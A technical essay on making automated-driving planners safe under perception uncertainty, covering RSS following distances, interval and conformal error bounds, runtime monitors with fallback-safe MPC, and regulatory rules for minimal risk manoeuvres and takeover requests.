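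*Robustifying Controller Specifications of Cyber-Physical Systems Against Perceptual Uncertainty* (Kobayashi, Salay and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a pool heater. The heater must bring the water to between 30 and 40 °C, but its thermometer may be wrong by up to 3 degrees. Suppose it shows 29 when the water is at 32. A controller that treats the reading as exact may heat the water by as much as 11 degrees, to 43. Under the rule above, the controller must allow for every temperature from 26 to 32. It must therefore add at least 4 degrees in case the water is at 26, and at most 8 in case it is at 32.

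The range of permitted actions shrinks as the error grows. An error of up to 5 degrees leaves only one setting, and a larger error leaves none. Kobayashi and colleagues detect such cases during design with their software, and suggest that the developer then install better sensors or relax the safety requirement.

The planner often needs to check only the worst case, because a speed that is safe 49 metres behind the lorry is also safe at 55 metres. But the possibilities can also require conflicting actions. Suppose the perception system cannot distinguish whether a dark shape ahead is a person or a shadow, and another car is following closely. The car must brake hard if the shape is a person, but braking hard for a shadow could cause a rear-end collision. The planner then has to find a milder response that is safe in both cases, and there may not be one.

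### A minimum distance to the lorry

The rule needs a definition of a safe action. Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017, provides a mathematical one. Czarnecki's slides from about 2019, *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, list its five rules, which prevent collisions if everyone follows them. A car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must not insist on its right of way, must be cautious where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

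The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. It assumes that the vehicle in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and that the car behind accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes only moderately:

d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed, ρ its reaction time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b the braking it can reliably achieve. For the vehicle in front, w is the speed and B the maximum braking. The first two terms give the distance the car covers while reacting, the third its braking distance, and the last the braking distance of the vehicle in front. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

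Suppose the car and the lorry are both travelling at 80 km/h (22.2 metres per second), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, the acceleration is 2 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s² and the lorry at 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then 11.1 + 0.25 + 67.4 − 30.9 = 47.9 metres. If the car gets closer than that, RSS requires a "proper response", which here means braking at 4 m/s² or harder.

RSS also gives "hazardous misperception" a precise meaning. According to Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, an error creates a potential safety risk if the perceived world permits an action that the real world does not. If the lorry is 1 m/s slower than perceived, the minimum distance is 50.6 metres. The error makes no difference at a distance of 60 metres, but at 49 metres it lets the planner keep following when it should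 already be braking.

### Adding perception errors to the formula

The formula assumes that the measured values are correct. *PURSS* (perceptual uncertainty-aware RSS), by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, replaces each measured value with an interval that contains the true value with a stated probability. In their example, the perception system measures the speed of the vehicle in front as 30 m/s, with an uncertainty of 1 m/s. The interval is 29 to 31 m/s at 68 per cent confidence and 28 to 32 m/s at 95 per cent. A higher confidence level widens the interval and therefore requires a larger gap between the vehicles.

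Suppose the lorry may be 1 m/s slower and 3 metres closer than measured. At that lower speed, the car needs a gap of 50.6 metres. A measured gap of 52 metres could be 49, so it is no longer enough, and the car must drop back until the measured gap is at least 53.6 metres.

The chosen action is safe in every world in the set of possible worlds, so it is safe if the set contains the real one. If the set contains the real world with probability p, the action is therefore safe with probability at least p. The probability may be higher than p, because the action can also be safe when the real world lies outside the set.

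The next table shows how the gap grows with the required confidence. It assumes that errors in the lorry's speed follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, and it leaves out errors in distance.

| Confidence in the speed interval | Lowest speed the lorry may have | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement taken as exact | 22.2 m/s | 47.9 m |
| 68% | 21.7 m/s | 49.3 m |
| 95% | 21.2 m/s | 50.6 m |
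| 99.99% | 20.3 m/s | 53.1 m |
| 99.9999999% | 19.2 m/s | 55.8 m |

The bottom row's figure of only eight extra metres for a one-in-a-billion risk assumes the bell curve holds for errors so rare that nobody has measured them. If a tracker starts following a car in the next lane instead of the lorry, the speed error can be many times larger than the curve allows.

The confidence must also apply to all the intervals at once. If speed and distance each have a 95 per cent interval, the chance that both are right could be as low as 90 per cent. With 20 such quantities and independent errors, all the intervals would be right about 36 per cent of the time. To get 95 per cent for the whole set, each interval would need a confidence of about 99.75 per cent.

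Assuming the worst value in every interval can also require a larger gap than the risk warrants, because the lorry is rarely both slower and closer by the full amount. Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, instead limit the probability that the car needs a larger safety distance than the one it applies. If the errors in speed and distance are independent and follow a bell curve, a measured gap of 52 metres in the lorry example keeps that probability to about 2.5 per cent, and the worst-case gap of 53.6 metres reduces it to about 0.3 per cent. But with a single camera the errors are unlikely to be independent, because speed and distance are both estimated from the apparent size of the same box.

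PURSS uses intervals for uncertain numbers and broader categories for uncertain classes. In Czarnecki's example, perception first checks whether anything is blocking the lane, and then whether it is a moving vehicle or a static object. If it cannot tell which with enough confidence, it reports only an obstruction, and the planner must choose an action that is safe in either case. If the lorry's polished tank caused this uncertainty, the planner would have to allow for a stationary object. This would remove the last term of the formula, so the car would need 79 metres instead of 48.

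Czarnecki also derives perception requirements from this. Perception must recognise whether the lane is blocked, and measure the distance to within 5 centimetres, with an error probability of 10⁻⁹ at all times within the ODD. For 90 per cent of the time, it must also tell a moving vehicle from a static object, and measure distance to within 25 centimetres and speed to within 0.5 m/s, with an error probability of only 10⁻⁴. The rest of the time, the car would have to drive more conservatively. He concluded at the time that nobody could assure machine learning to the level required for collision avoidance, and saw its role as reducing risks further ahead.

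Salay and colleagues acknowledge that greater caution may slow the car's progress, and leave the trade-off to future work. Czarnecki adds that even a car following ordinary RSS drives more conservatively than people do, for example when merging. Uncertainty about the vehicle and the road requires still more caution. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* finds that allowing for the worst case may greatly restrict what the car can do, and that safety sometimes cannot be guaranteed, especially if conditions change during hard braking. In the lorry example, if the car can rely on only 3 m/s² of braking instead of 4, the minimum distance rises from 48 to 70 metres.

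### Enlarging the boxes

PURSS needs intervals that contain the truth at the stated rate. Salay and colleagues note that a neural network can provide its own uncertainty estimates, but these must be calibrated. Hoss and colleagues give an example of poor calibration, in which a network assigns a probability of 80 to 90 per cent to a group of pedestrian detections, but only 70 per cent of them are correct. Since confidence scores are often misleading, several methods derive the intervals' bounds from measured errors instead.

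Schuster, Seferis, Burton and Cheng enlarge every detected box by a verified margin so that it covers the whole object. The size of such a margin follows from intersection over union (IoU), which measures how closely the detected and true boxes overlap. If tests show that the IoU is always at least τ, the real object can extend beyond the detected box on one side by at most 1/τ − 1 times the box's width. Since the object could extend on either side, the planner has to add that amount to both, so the width grows by a factor of 2/τ − 1. With a minimum IoU of 0.8, a box 20 pixels wide becomes 30 pixels wide.

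This protects against a box that is shifted or too small, but it can greatly change the distance estimate. The real object may be up to 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as wide as the detected box. If a single camera judges distance from width, a lorry reported at 52 metres might be only 42 metres away, well inside the minimum distance. The detector would need an IoU of at least 0.92 to show that the lorry was at least 48 metres away. Radar or lidar, which measure distance directly, would allow a smaller margin.

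### Conformal prediction

The enlargement factor depends on a minimum IoU that holds for every object, which is hard to establish. Conformal prediction requires only a collection of past errors, and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution. It works as follows:

1. Engineers collect n labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute perception's error on each.
2. They choose a permitted failure rate α and sort the errors by size.
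3. They take the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

With 99 examples and a failure rate of 5 per cent, the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 3 metres, a measured distance of 52 metres becomes an interval from 49 to 55 metres, which contains the true distance with probability at least 95 per cent.

The guarantee holds if the new case and the 99 examples are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to occur in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95 per cent chance of being among the 95 smallest. Exchangeability fails when the examples are consecutive frames from one drive and the new frame comes from another, or when the examples were recorded at noon and the new image was taken at sunset.

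Even when the assumption holds, the 95 per cent is an average over all conditions. For example, a dataset might have nine in ten recordings from daylight and the rest from dusk. If 99 per cent of errors are inside the bound in daylight but only 59 per cent are at dusk, the average is still 95 per cent. A car at dusk would have far less protection than that figure suggests.

In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025), Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with a top speed of 1 metre per second. The robot had to cross areas of 70 by 25 metres containing a person, a car, a lorry and nine trees, staying at least 4 metres from the person but only half a metre from a tree. It divided its surroundings into a grid and estimated the probability of each label for every cell. The method used 50 calibration environments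 to set the minimum probability at which a label counted as possible. For each cell, the planner then used the possible label that required the greatest distance.

They compared this planner with one that treated the map's probabilities as accurate and one that used only the most likely label. They counted a map as correct if every set of possible labels contained the true label throughout the trip.

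| Planner | Success rate required | Correct maps | Successful missions | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Probabilities at face value | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

At a required success rate of 90 per cent, the conformal planner failed in 2 of 61 environments, while the planner that treated the map's probabilities as accurate failed in about 14. At 95 per cent, they failed in one and about four, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the other planners' failures involved a person partly hidden by trees. The most likely label was "tree", but the conformal set also included "person", so the robot kept its distance. This caution made the path almost 50 per cent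 longer than when the planner used only the most likely label.

Sundarsingh and colleagues then changed the number and position of the trees and simulated dusk and dawn, without recalibrating. The share of correct maps fell from 90.2 to 80.3 per cent, below the guaranteed 90 per cent. The share of successful missions fell only from 96.7 to 93.4 per cent, because a wrong label often had no effect on the path. The changes to the trees did more harm than the changes in light. The bound therefore failed because the layout of the scene changed, which a check of weather or brightness would not have detected.

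The size of the calibration set also limits how strong the guarantee can be. With n examples, the smallest failure rate the method can usefully support is 1/(n + 1), or about 2 per cent for the 50 environments. A rate of 10⁻⁴, which Czarnecki wants for the less critical perception task, would take 9,999 environments, and 10⁻⁹ would take about a billion. More frames from the same environments would not help, because each environment counts as one example. Conformal prediction can replace an untested confidence score with a measured bound, but a road vehicle needs other evidence for its rarest and most dangerous errors.

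### Avoiding regions the network does not know

Conformal sets describe what may be in a place. Another approach estimates how well the network can judge each part of the image, and keeps the vehicle out of parts it cannot judge. Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, developed such a planner for a simulated lunar rover. Their competence score estimates the probability that the network's answer is right:

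competence = P(answer right, if the input is familiar) × P(input familiar)

Competence is the product of two factors. The first comes from the network's own output, and the second comes from the reconstruction error of another network, which fills in a missing part of the image. For example, factors of 0.95 and 0.4 give a competence of 0.38. The planner generates many possible paths, finds the lowest competence along each one, discards paths where it falls below a threshold, and picks the best of the rest. If none remains, the rover backs up slightly and turns.

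The rover had never seen astronauts or human-made structures during training. The results of 50 trials around such obstacles are below. The totals can exceed 100 per cent because a rover that collided could still reach its goal.

| Information used by the planner | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 70% |
| One score for the whole image | 10% | 4% |
| Regional scores | 88% | 8% |
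| Both | 100% | 4% |

The planners with regional scores in this table chose among paths, while the one with a single score could only back up and turn. That planner avoided nearly all collisions but ran out of time in 90 per cent of the trials. An image-level flag has the same drawback on a motorway, where the car also can't reverse.

The scores are not a verified bound. The calculation assumes that the network's probabilities are accurate for familiar inputs and that reconstruction errors follow a bell curve. Pohland and Tomlin report that mistakes in the scores can still lead to collisions. The rover also has no visual memory, so it can hit an obstacle that has left its camera's view.

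*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) presents a method for POMDPs, which are planning problems in which the system has only a probability for each possible state. When perception is too uncertain, the method ignores its output and treats every state as equally probable. One version switches at a fixed threshold. Another shifts gradually towards equal probabilities and reaches them once uncertainty exceeds 0.5.

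Assigning equal probabilities to all possible states is less cautious than requiring an action to be safe in every one of them. If "a fast car 40 metres behind" is one of 100 equally probable states, a planner that minimises average loss gives it a weight of 1 per cent, and may still pull out if the benefit of overtaking is large enough. The stricter rule forbids the lane change because it would be unsafe in that one state.

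### Errors that change the plan

Calculating a bound for every object in view would take a lot of computation, and most of it would be irrelevant. It does not matter whether a distant sign is 180 or 190 metres away if the car would do the same in both cases. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) argues that systems which predict how a scene will develop should focus on information that could change the action, and detect when they have too little evidence to act.

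*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SIGMA, a system that determines when a car should query a large vision-language model on a remote server for help with an uncertain scene. SIGMA generates several plausible versions of the scene, varying what the objects are and where they are, and runs the planner on each. It then estimates how much resolving the uncertainty would reduce the planner's cost, which combines path length, travel time, smoothness and collision risk.

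Suppose an object in the lane is equally likely to be an empty bag or a rock. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 to driving over the bag and 14 to going around it. Without further information, the car has to go around. If the remote model could identify the object, the penalty would fall by 4 in half the cases, an expected gain of 2. If the object were on the hard shoulder, the car would take the same path either way, so the gain would be zero however uncertain the object's identity was.

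In the driving simulator CARLA, Chen and colleagues report 50 per cent fewer unnecessary requests with SIGMA than with a fixed schedule. The rate of successful trips rose by more than 6 per cent, and trips among moving obstacles took up to 26.2 per cent less time. Because the comparison is with a fixed schedule, these figures do not show whether SIGMA is safer than a planner that allows for every possible world.

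An expected gain can also obscure a rare but disastrous outcome. If one in 1,000 possible versions of the scene contains a hidden pedestrian, its effect on the average depends on how heavily engineers weighted collision risk and whether the system generated that version at all. This matters less in SIGMA because the planner in the car keeps control and enlarges obstacles to allow for errors in their position. The score is used only to decide whether to seek more information. Using it to decide which errors the planner may ignore would need a much stronger argument.

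### When the bound no longer holds

In all these methods, a bound measured inside the domain gives no guarantee about errors outside it, as the rearranged trees showed. The bound also cannot cover an object that perception misses, because a missed car has no box to enlarge and no measured distance to put an interval around. Sundarsingh and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantee. If the robot's sensor returns no measurement from a cell within its range, the planner treats the cell as free.

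The out-of-domain flag can help with the first problem. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2018) name seven sources of uncertainty. Engineers can examine six of them at least partly before release: unclear concepts, gaps in the development data, scenes that hide information, sensor limits, labelling mistakes and doubt about what the model has learned. The seventh is that the road may differ from the development data, and for this Czarnecki and Salay propose detecting unfamiliar inputs while the car drives. The planner can then treat a flag as a sign that the 3-metre bound may no longer apply to the latest image.

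Engineers can account for the monitor when they calibrate the error bound. They first fix the monitor's settings, then run it on the calibration recordings, discard every recording it flags, and calculate the bound from the rest. The bound then applies to new inputs from the same source that the monitor does not flag. For flagged inputs, the planner needs a wider bound from separate recordings. Without such recordings, it has to drop the manoeuvres that depend on the measurement or use a fallback.

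A flag for unfamiliar scenes is most valuable when perception is already very reliable in familiar ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 distance measurements come from unfamiliar scenes, that 20 of those 100 have errors beyond the planner's bound, and that the monitor flags 18 of those 20. If the bound holds for 95 per cent of measurements in familiar scenes, another 495 errors exceed it there, and the monitor catches 18 of 515 excessive errors. If the bound holds for 99.99 per cent of measurements in familiar scenes and the figures for unfamiliar scenes stay the same, only about one error exceeds it in familiar scenes, and the monitor catches 18 of about 21.

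Missed objects are harder to plan for. The set of possible worlds can include vehicles that perception has not reported, as UN Regulation No. 157 requires for a fast vehicle just beyond the rear sensors' range. But the planner cannot assume an undetected obstacle everywhere, because the car could then never move. It can use the monitor's regional flags to choose where to assume one. For example, the planner treats an apparently empty left lane as empty until the monitor flags that region. The set then also includes a world with a fast car there, so pulling out is no longer safe in every world.

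If perception misses the car and the monitor raises no flag, the planner uses a wrong set of worlds without any warning. In about 2019, Czarnecki considered out-of-distribution detection "still far from being useful in practice", and none of the five monitors that Salvi and colleagues tested in 2025 was clearly better than chance at finding missed stopped cars. A flag is the right kind of signal that a bound no longer holds, but there is little evidence so far that monitors raise it reliably for missed objects.

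A late flag also increases the minimum distance under the RSS formula. If a perception error delays the car's response to the braking lorry by half a second until the monitor raises a flag, the reaction time rises from 0.5 seconds to 1 second and the minimum distance from 48 to 66 metres. A car that keeps only 54 metres, enough for errors of 1 m/s and 3 metres, has not allowed for that delay.

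## Fallback: keeping a safe way out and using it

If the front camera stops delivering usable images, the car behind the lorry needs a fallback, because keeping a wider gap or giving up overtaking cannot solve the problem. Engineers have to decide in advance whether the car should continue its trip in a degraded mode or end it.

Ferreira and Fallahi treat this decision as part of the vehicle's design. For each fault, the developer chooses between normal driving, degraded driving and only a minimal risk manoeuvre, which determines which capabilities must survive the fault. To keep following the lorry for another hour without its front camera, the car needs other sensors that can detect the lane and everything in it. If it only has to stop, it needs brakes, steering and a good estimate of its lane for a few seconds. The hardware for stopping may be cheaper, but a developer who chooses it accepts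 that the car will stop on the motorway whenever that camera fails.

### A reserve plan at every step

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) argue in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* that a fallback can create dangers of its own. For example, a delivery drone that lands as soon as its vision fails may come down on a busy road. Many designs assume that a safe fallback is always available, whereas their method ensures that one is available before anything has failed. It builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a computer plans some way ahead, carries out only the first command, and then plans again from new measurements.

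The designer first chooses a set E of tolerated errors. The error is e = x − x̂, where x is the vehicle's true state (position, direction and speed) and x̂ is the perception system's estimate of it. Perception counts as reliable while e lies in E. As in error-resilient planning, a large set makes normal driving more cautious, while a small one triggers the fallback more often.

The method also assumes that some simple measurement, such as speed from the wheels, stays accurate when perception fails. A recovery set is a set of safe states that the vehicle can maintain with this measurement alone. In symbols, if g(x) is the simple measurement, π the rule that turns it into a command, and f the function that gives the next state, then

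f(x, π(g(x)), w) lies in the recovery set

for every state x in the set and every expected disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. A drone standing in a field with its rotors off meets this condition, since it needs no obstacle detector to stay there.

At each step the computer produces two plans:

- The normal plan uses perception and pursues the goal of the trip.
- The reserve plan uses only the simple measurement and reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every expected disturbance and every tolerated error.

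Both plans start with the same command, so after carrying it out the vehicle can still follow the rest of the reserve plan if the monitor raises a flag at the next step. Sinha and colleagues prove that the vehicle stays within its safety limits as long as the monitor raises the flag no later than the first error outside E. This holds however large perception errors become after the flag, because the reserve plan doesn't use perception.

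Keeping a reserve plan also changes how the vehicle moves when nothing is wrong. In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground where it must not land, with safe landing areas on both sides. It slowed before the strip, kept the near side within reach, and crossed only when it had found a plan that reached the far side. With a second controller, which planned a fallback only after the vision had failed, the drone crashed on the strip. The simulated monitor was perfect, so the comparison tests the planning but not how well a real monitor would detect the failure.

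### From an anomaly score to an alarm

The proof needs a monitor that rarely misses the first excessive error. Sinha and colleagues build one from any anomaly score, meaning a number that is supposed to rise as perception becomes less trustworthy, and use a form of conformal prediction to set the threshold:

1. Engineers run the vehicle many times with a supervisor that has access to the true state and triggers the fallback at the first excessive error.
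2. They record the anomaly score at that moment. Runs without an excessive error contribute nothing.
3. They set the threshold low enough to catch all but a chosen share δ of the n recorded failures.

When a new failure occurs, the monitor then misses it with probability at most δ + 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded failures. With 49 recorded failures and δ = 10 per cent, the bound is 12 per cent. Each run counts only once, so similarity between successive frames does not weaken the guarantee.

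The bound holds even if the score is unrelated to perception errors, but a threshold that caught 90 per cent of failures would then also flag about 90 per cent of ordinary moments. The quality of the score therefore determines how often the vehicle stops unnecessarily.

The usual limits of conformal prediction apply here. Bounding the failure rate at a very low level requires very many examples, and only drives with a failure count. If later trips differ from the calibration runs, the bound grows by an extra term, which Sinha and colleagues concede nobody can calculate tightly without further assumptions.

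### The taxiing aircraft

Their main experiment used the flight simulator X-Plane 11. An aircraft taxied down a runway at constant speed while a neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. The network had learned from 40,000 labelled images, all taken on clear mornings. Each test began in clear conditions, but rain, snow or darkness could then degrade the view. In a demonstration of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, and every aircraft without a fallback left the runway.

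The tolerated error set allowed 7 degrees of heading and 1.3 metres of sideways position, while the safety limit was 6 metres from the centre line. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor's anomaly score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear mornings. Sinha and colleagues calibrated the threshold with 100 runs and tested it on another 900.

The share of missed failures stayed below the bound at every setting, and false alarms were close to zero even with a bound of 5 per cent. With a bound of 10 per cent, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80 per cent of those that stopped would otherwise have left it. The other stops were unnecessary, but a stop counted as a false alarm only if perception stayed within its tolerated error throughout the run. Some errors exceeded the tolerance but would never have taken the aircraft off the runway.

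Sinha and colleagues stress that calibration needed only 100 runs, whereas the perception network needed 40,000 images. This comparison is somewhat generous, because each run contains many images and the true position must be known throughout. The result is still encouraging, because calibration did not require retraining the network.

The experiment is much simpler than road traffic. Nothing approaches the aircraft from behind, and a stationary aircraft on the simulated runway is safe by definition. The method also cannot return to normal operation after a fallback. That is acceptable for an aircraft that can wait for help, but much less so for a car whose front camera was blinded for two seconds as it passed under a bridge on a motorway.

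### Is there a recovery set on a motorway?

A car stopped on the hard shoulder comes closest to the definition. It needs no perception to stay there, and it is outside the normal flow of traffic. Getting there is harder because the car must detect where the shoulder begins and whether anyone is standing on it.

The car can stop in its own lane with much less information. Braking at 4 m/s² from 80 km/h takes 5.6 seconds and 62 metres. If the lane is straight and 3.75 metres wide, and the car is 1.9 metres wide and drives in the middle, it has about 0.9 metres to spare on each side. A heading error of more than 0.9 degrees would take it over the lane marking before it stopped. An error of 7 degrees, which the aircraft could tolerate, would put the car 7.5 metres to one side. A motorway car therefore needs a much smaller tolerated error set.

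The minimum gap to the lorry already protects part of this reserve plan. A car that keeps the 48 metres from the earlier example can stop in its lane without detecting the lorry again, if it starts braking within the assumed half second and no other vehicle cuts in.

Strictly speaking, though, a standstill in the lane is not a recovery set, because the definition requires safety under every expected disturbance and a stopped car can do nothing about a vehicle approaching from behind. Engineers can include the lane only by assuming that other drivers will see the car and stop. A driver who approaches at 130 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 163 metres to stop, which may be farther than the driver can see in fog or around a bend.

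An exit or a service area is usually a better place to stop, but it may be several kilometres away. The car can go there only if its remaining perception is good enough for degraded driving the whole way.

The choice of recovery set also decides whether the car may overtake. While the car is alongside the lorry, it can't reach the hard shoulder without crossing the right lane, and it can't cross that lane blind. If engineers accept only the hard shoulder, the car has no reserve plan in the left lane, so the planner must never pull out. If they also accept a standstill in the left lane, the car may overtake, but one badly timed flag would leave it stationary in the fastest traffic. I doubt a manufacturer would accept either result, so a motorway car probably needs a backup sensor it can use to at least get past the lorry and over to the right.

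### Keeping several ways out open

Later work adds a choice between fallbacks. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues combine a fast anomaly detector with a slower large language model. When the detector flags an anomaly, the language model analyses what is unusual about the scene and selects a fallback. The planner keeps every candidate fallback reachable until that selection is made.

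Waiting for the model restricts the vehicle more than holding a single reserve plan does. If the model took two seconds, the car behind the lorry would travel 44 metres at 80 km/h, so a lay-by 40 metres ahead could no longer be an option. The planner can guarantee that the car reaches the place the model selects, but not that the place is suitable.

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does the slow work early, by looking for fallback destinations and possible dangers during normal operation. When a monitor triggers, the system only has to plan a path to one of the destinations that avoids areas it has marked as unsafe. This suits a motorway, where the next exits and lay-bys are on the map long before the car needs one.

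### Where the car stops

Standards bodies have begun to classify minimal risk manoeuvres by where the vehicle stops. ISO (2024) published the first part of its standard 23793 in July 2024, which classifies the manoeuvres and gives principles for choosing between them. According to *ISO 23793-1:2024*, a summary by the standards seller iTeh Standards, this part also sets control strategies and tests for the two simplest types, the straight stop and the in-lane stop. A second part, on stopping on the road shoulder, is still a committee draft. The table also includes a stop at a chosen place, such as a service area.

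| Manoeuvre | What the car must still be able to do | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Brake | The car leaves its lane in a bend |
| In-lane stop | Brake and follow its lane | Traffic from behind |
| Road shoulder stop | Find free space on the shoulder and steer into it | People or vehicles on the shoulder; traffic passing close by |
| Stop at a chosen place | Keep driving in a degraded mode | A longer drive with reduced capabilities |

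Braking to a stop without steering is tolerable only on a straight road. In a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that does this from 80 km/h stops 1.9 metres from the centre of its lane, partly in the next lane or on the shoulder. From 130 km/h, it would stop about 13 metres from the centre.

Each option further down the table takes the car to a safer place but relies more on systems that may just have failed. The best choice therefore depends on what still works and how soon the car must stop. Ferreira and Fallahi cite a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that when and how a car stops both affect safety.

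The ISO standard covers the manoeuvre from start to end but, as iTeh Standards notes, not how the system detects that a manoeuvre is necessary. A car could therefore pass every test in the standard even if its monitor never signalled that one was needed.

### Ten seconds for the driver

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157*, assumes that a driver is in the seat and can take over. The system asks for this with a "transition demand". In the 2023 text from the United Nations, the sequence is as follows:

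| Time | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Start of the request | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other activities on the car's displays |
| After 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded, and switches on the hazard lights |
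| At standstill | Switches itself off; the car may not move again without manual input |

During the manoeuvre, the system should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², apart from very short jolts to alert the driver and cases of severe failure.

If the end of automated driving is foreseeable, for instance at the end of the motorway, the system must request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before that point. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 metres before the end. At 80 km/h, 284 metres are enough.

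The system cannot prepare this way for an unplanned event. The regulation's examples include bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry. The system must ask the driver to take over as soon as it detects such an event, and keep driving while it waits. It may slow down, but it may not stop the car unless the situation requires it.

This rule causes trouble when a flag on the front camera triggers the request. At 80 km/h, the car travels 222 metres during the ten seconds, probably much farther than the road it had detected as clear before the flag. The method of Sinha and colleagues would switch to the reserve plan at the next step, but the regulation allows an immediate minimal risk manoeuvre only after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle. It describes a severe system failure as a very improbable one, of the kind associated with essential parts such as a control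 unit. The loss of a single sensor counts only if something else also affects safe operation. Low sun in a working camera is unlikely to fit that description.

In the meantime, the system must still carry out an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent, though it can do so only if a sensor detects the obstacle. It can also slow down. Braking gently at 1 m/s² for ten seconds reduces the speed from 80 to 44 km/h. A manufacturer that relies on this rule needs perception that remains good enough for ten seconds after the flag, so even a car designed only to stop must be capable of degraded driving.

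The driver may not respond at all. The system has to check continuously that the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. These signs may be up to 30 seconds old. After that, the system must warn the driver, and it has another 15 seconds before it must issue the transition demand. If a driver loses consciousness and the system uses all of this time, the minimal risk manoeuvre begins after 55 seconds at the earliest. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 2 kilometres in that time. The delay is harmless as long as perception works, but if a monitor raises a flag just after the driver has passed out, the fallback still depends on a driver who cannot take over.

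The 2026 UN regulation for driverless systems cannot always rely on a driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its drafters were still changing the fallback requirements in the final amendments.

### Reaching the hard shoulder

Regulation No. 157 requires the system to stop where the risk is lowest under the circumstances. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. It normally waits at least three seconds after the manoeuvre starts before changing lanes, unless the shoulder is about to end, a failure leaves less time, or the lane change is no more critical than a regular one.

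The United Nations text relaxes the rules for the gap behind the car in this situation. The car may make an approaching vehicle brake at up to 3.7 m/s² instead of 3, and may leave a gap of only half a second's travel if it is moving towards slower traffic or the shoulder. The system also only has to "aim" to keep within these limits.

For the hard shoulder itself, the system assumes that an unseen vehicle is approaching at 80 km/h or at 40 km/h more than its own speed, whichever is slower. If the car has already slowed to 40 km/h, the approaching vehicle would be 11.1 metres per second faster. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, the car needs a clear view of

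11.1 × 0.4 + 11.1² / (2 × 3.7) + 11.1 × 0.5 ≈ 27 metres

behind it on the shoulder. To pull out into the left lane at the same speed on a motorway with a limit of 130 km/h, it would need 210 metres. A rear sensor that is too poor for overtaking may therefore be good enough for reaching the shoulder.

The view ahead is the greater difficulty. Broken-down cars and their passengers are most likely to be on the shoulder, and a car whose front camera has failed may be unable to detect them. The regulation allows the lane change only if it can be considered to minimise the risk. Otherwise the car stops in its lane, because the camera failure that made the stop necessary also prevents it from using the shoulder, the best place to stop.

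### When the fallback is a person elsewhere

A driverless car can request help from a remote operator. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice, such as a suggested path around an obstacle, while the automated driving system continues to drive. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes over a radio link.

Remote help cannot quickly make up for failed perception. If an operator needs ten seconds to look at the scene and answer, a car at 80 km/h travels 222 metres in that time. Remote help is therefore more useful once the car has stopped or is moving slowly and needs a way to continue.

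Brettin and colleagues examine what happens if the connection fails while a remote operator is helping. In their example, an automated car reaches road works outside its ODD, and the operator starts to guide it through. Halfway along, the connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car. The automated driving system can't be relied on to stop safely, because it wasn't designed for these road works. The car could hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and cause a rear-end collision. SAE J3016 gives little guidance here, because its fallback rules assume that a system is leaving its ODD, and this car has already left it.

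Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection for teleoperation. They propose limiting the teleoperation ODD to conditions where a dedicated onboard system can still carry out an adequate minimal risk maneuver if the connection drops. The safety argument then depends on that system, and a lost connection is treated as an ordinary event with a planned response.

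This resembles the reserve plan of Sinha and colleagues, with the radio link in place of perception, and it has a similar drawback. If the road works have no place where the car could safely stop by itself, the operator may not take it through, even though the connection would probably have held. The dedicated system also needs sensors and software that work among cones and temporary markings, which the main system could not handle. The paper gives a worked example but no road test, so it does not show that such a system can be built at a reasonable price.

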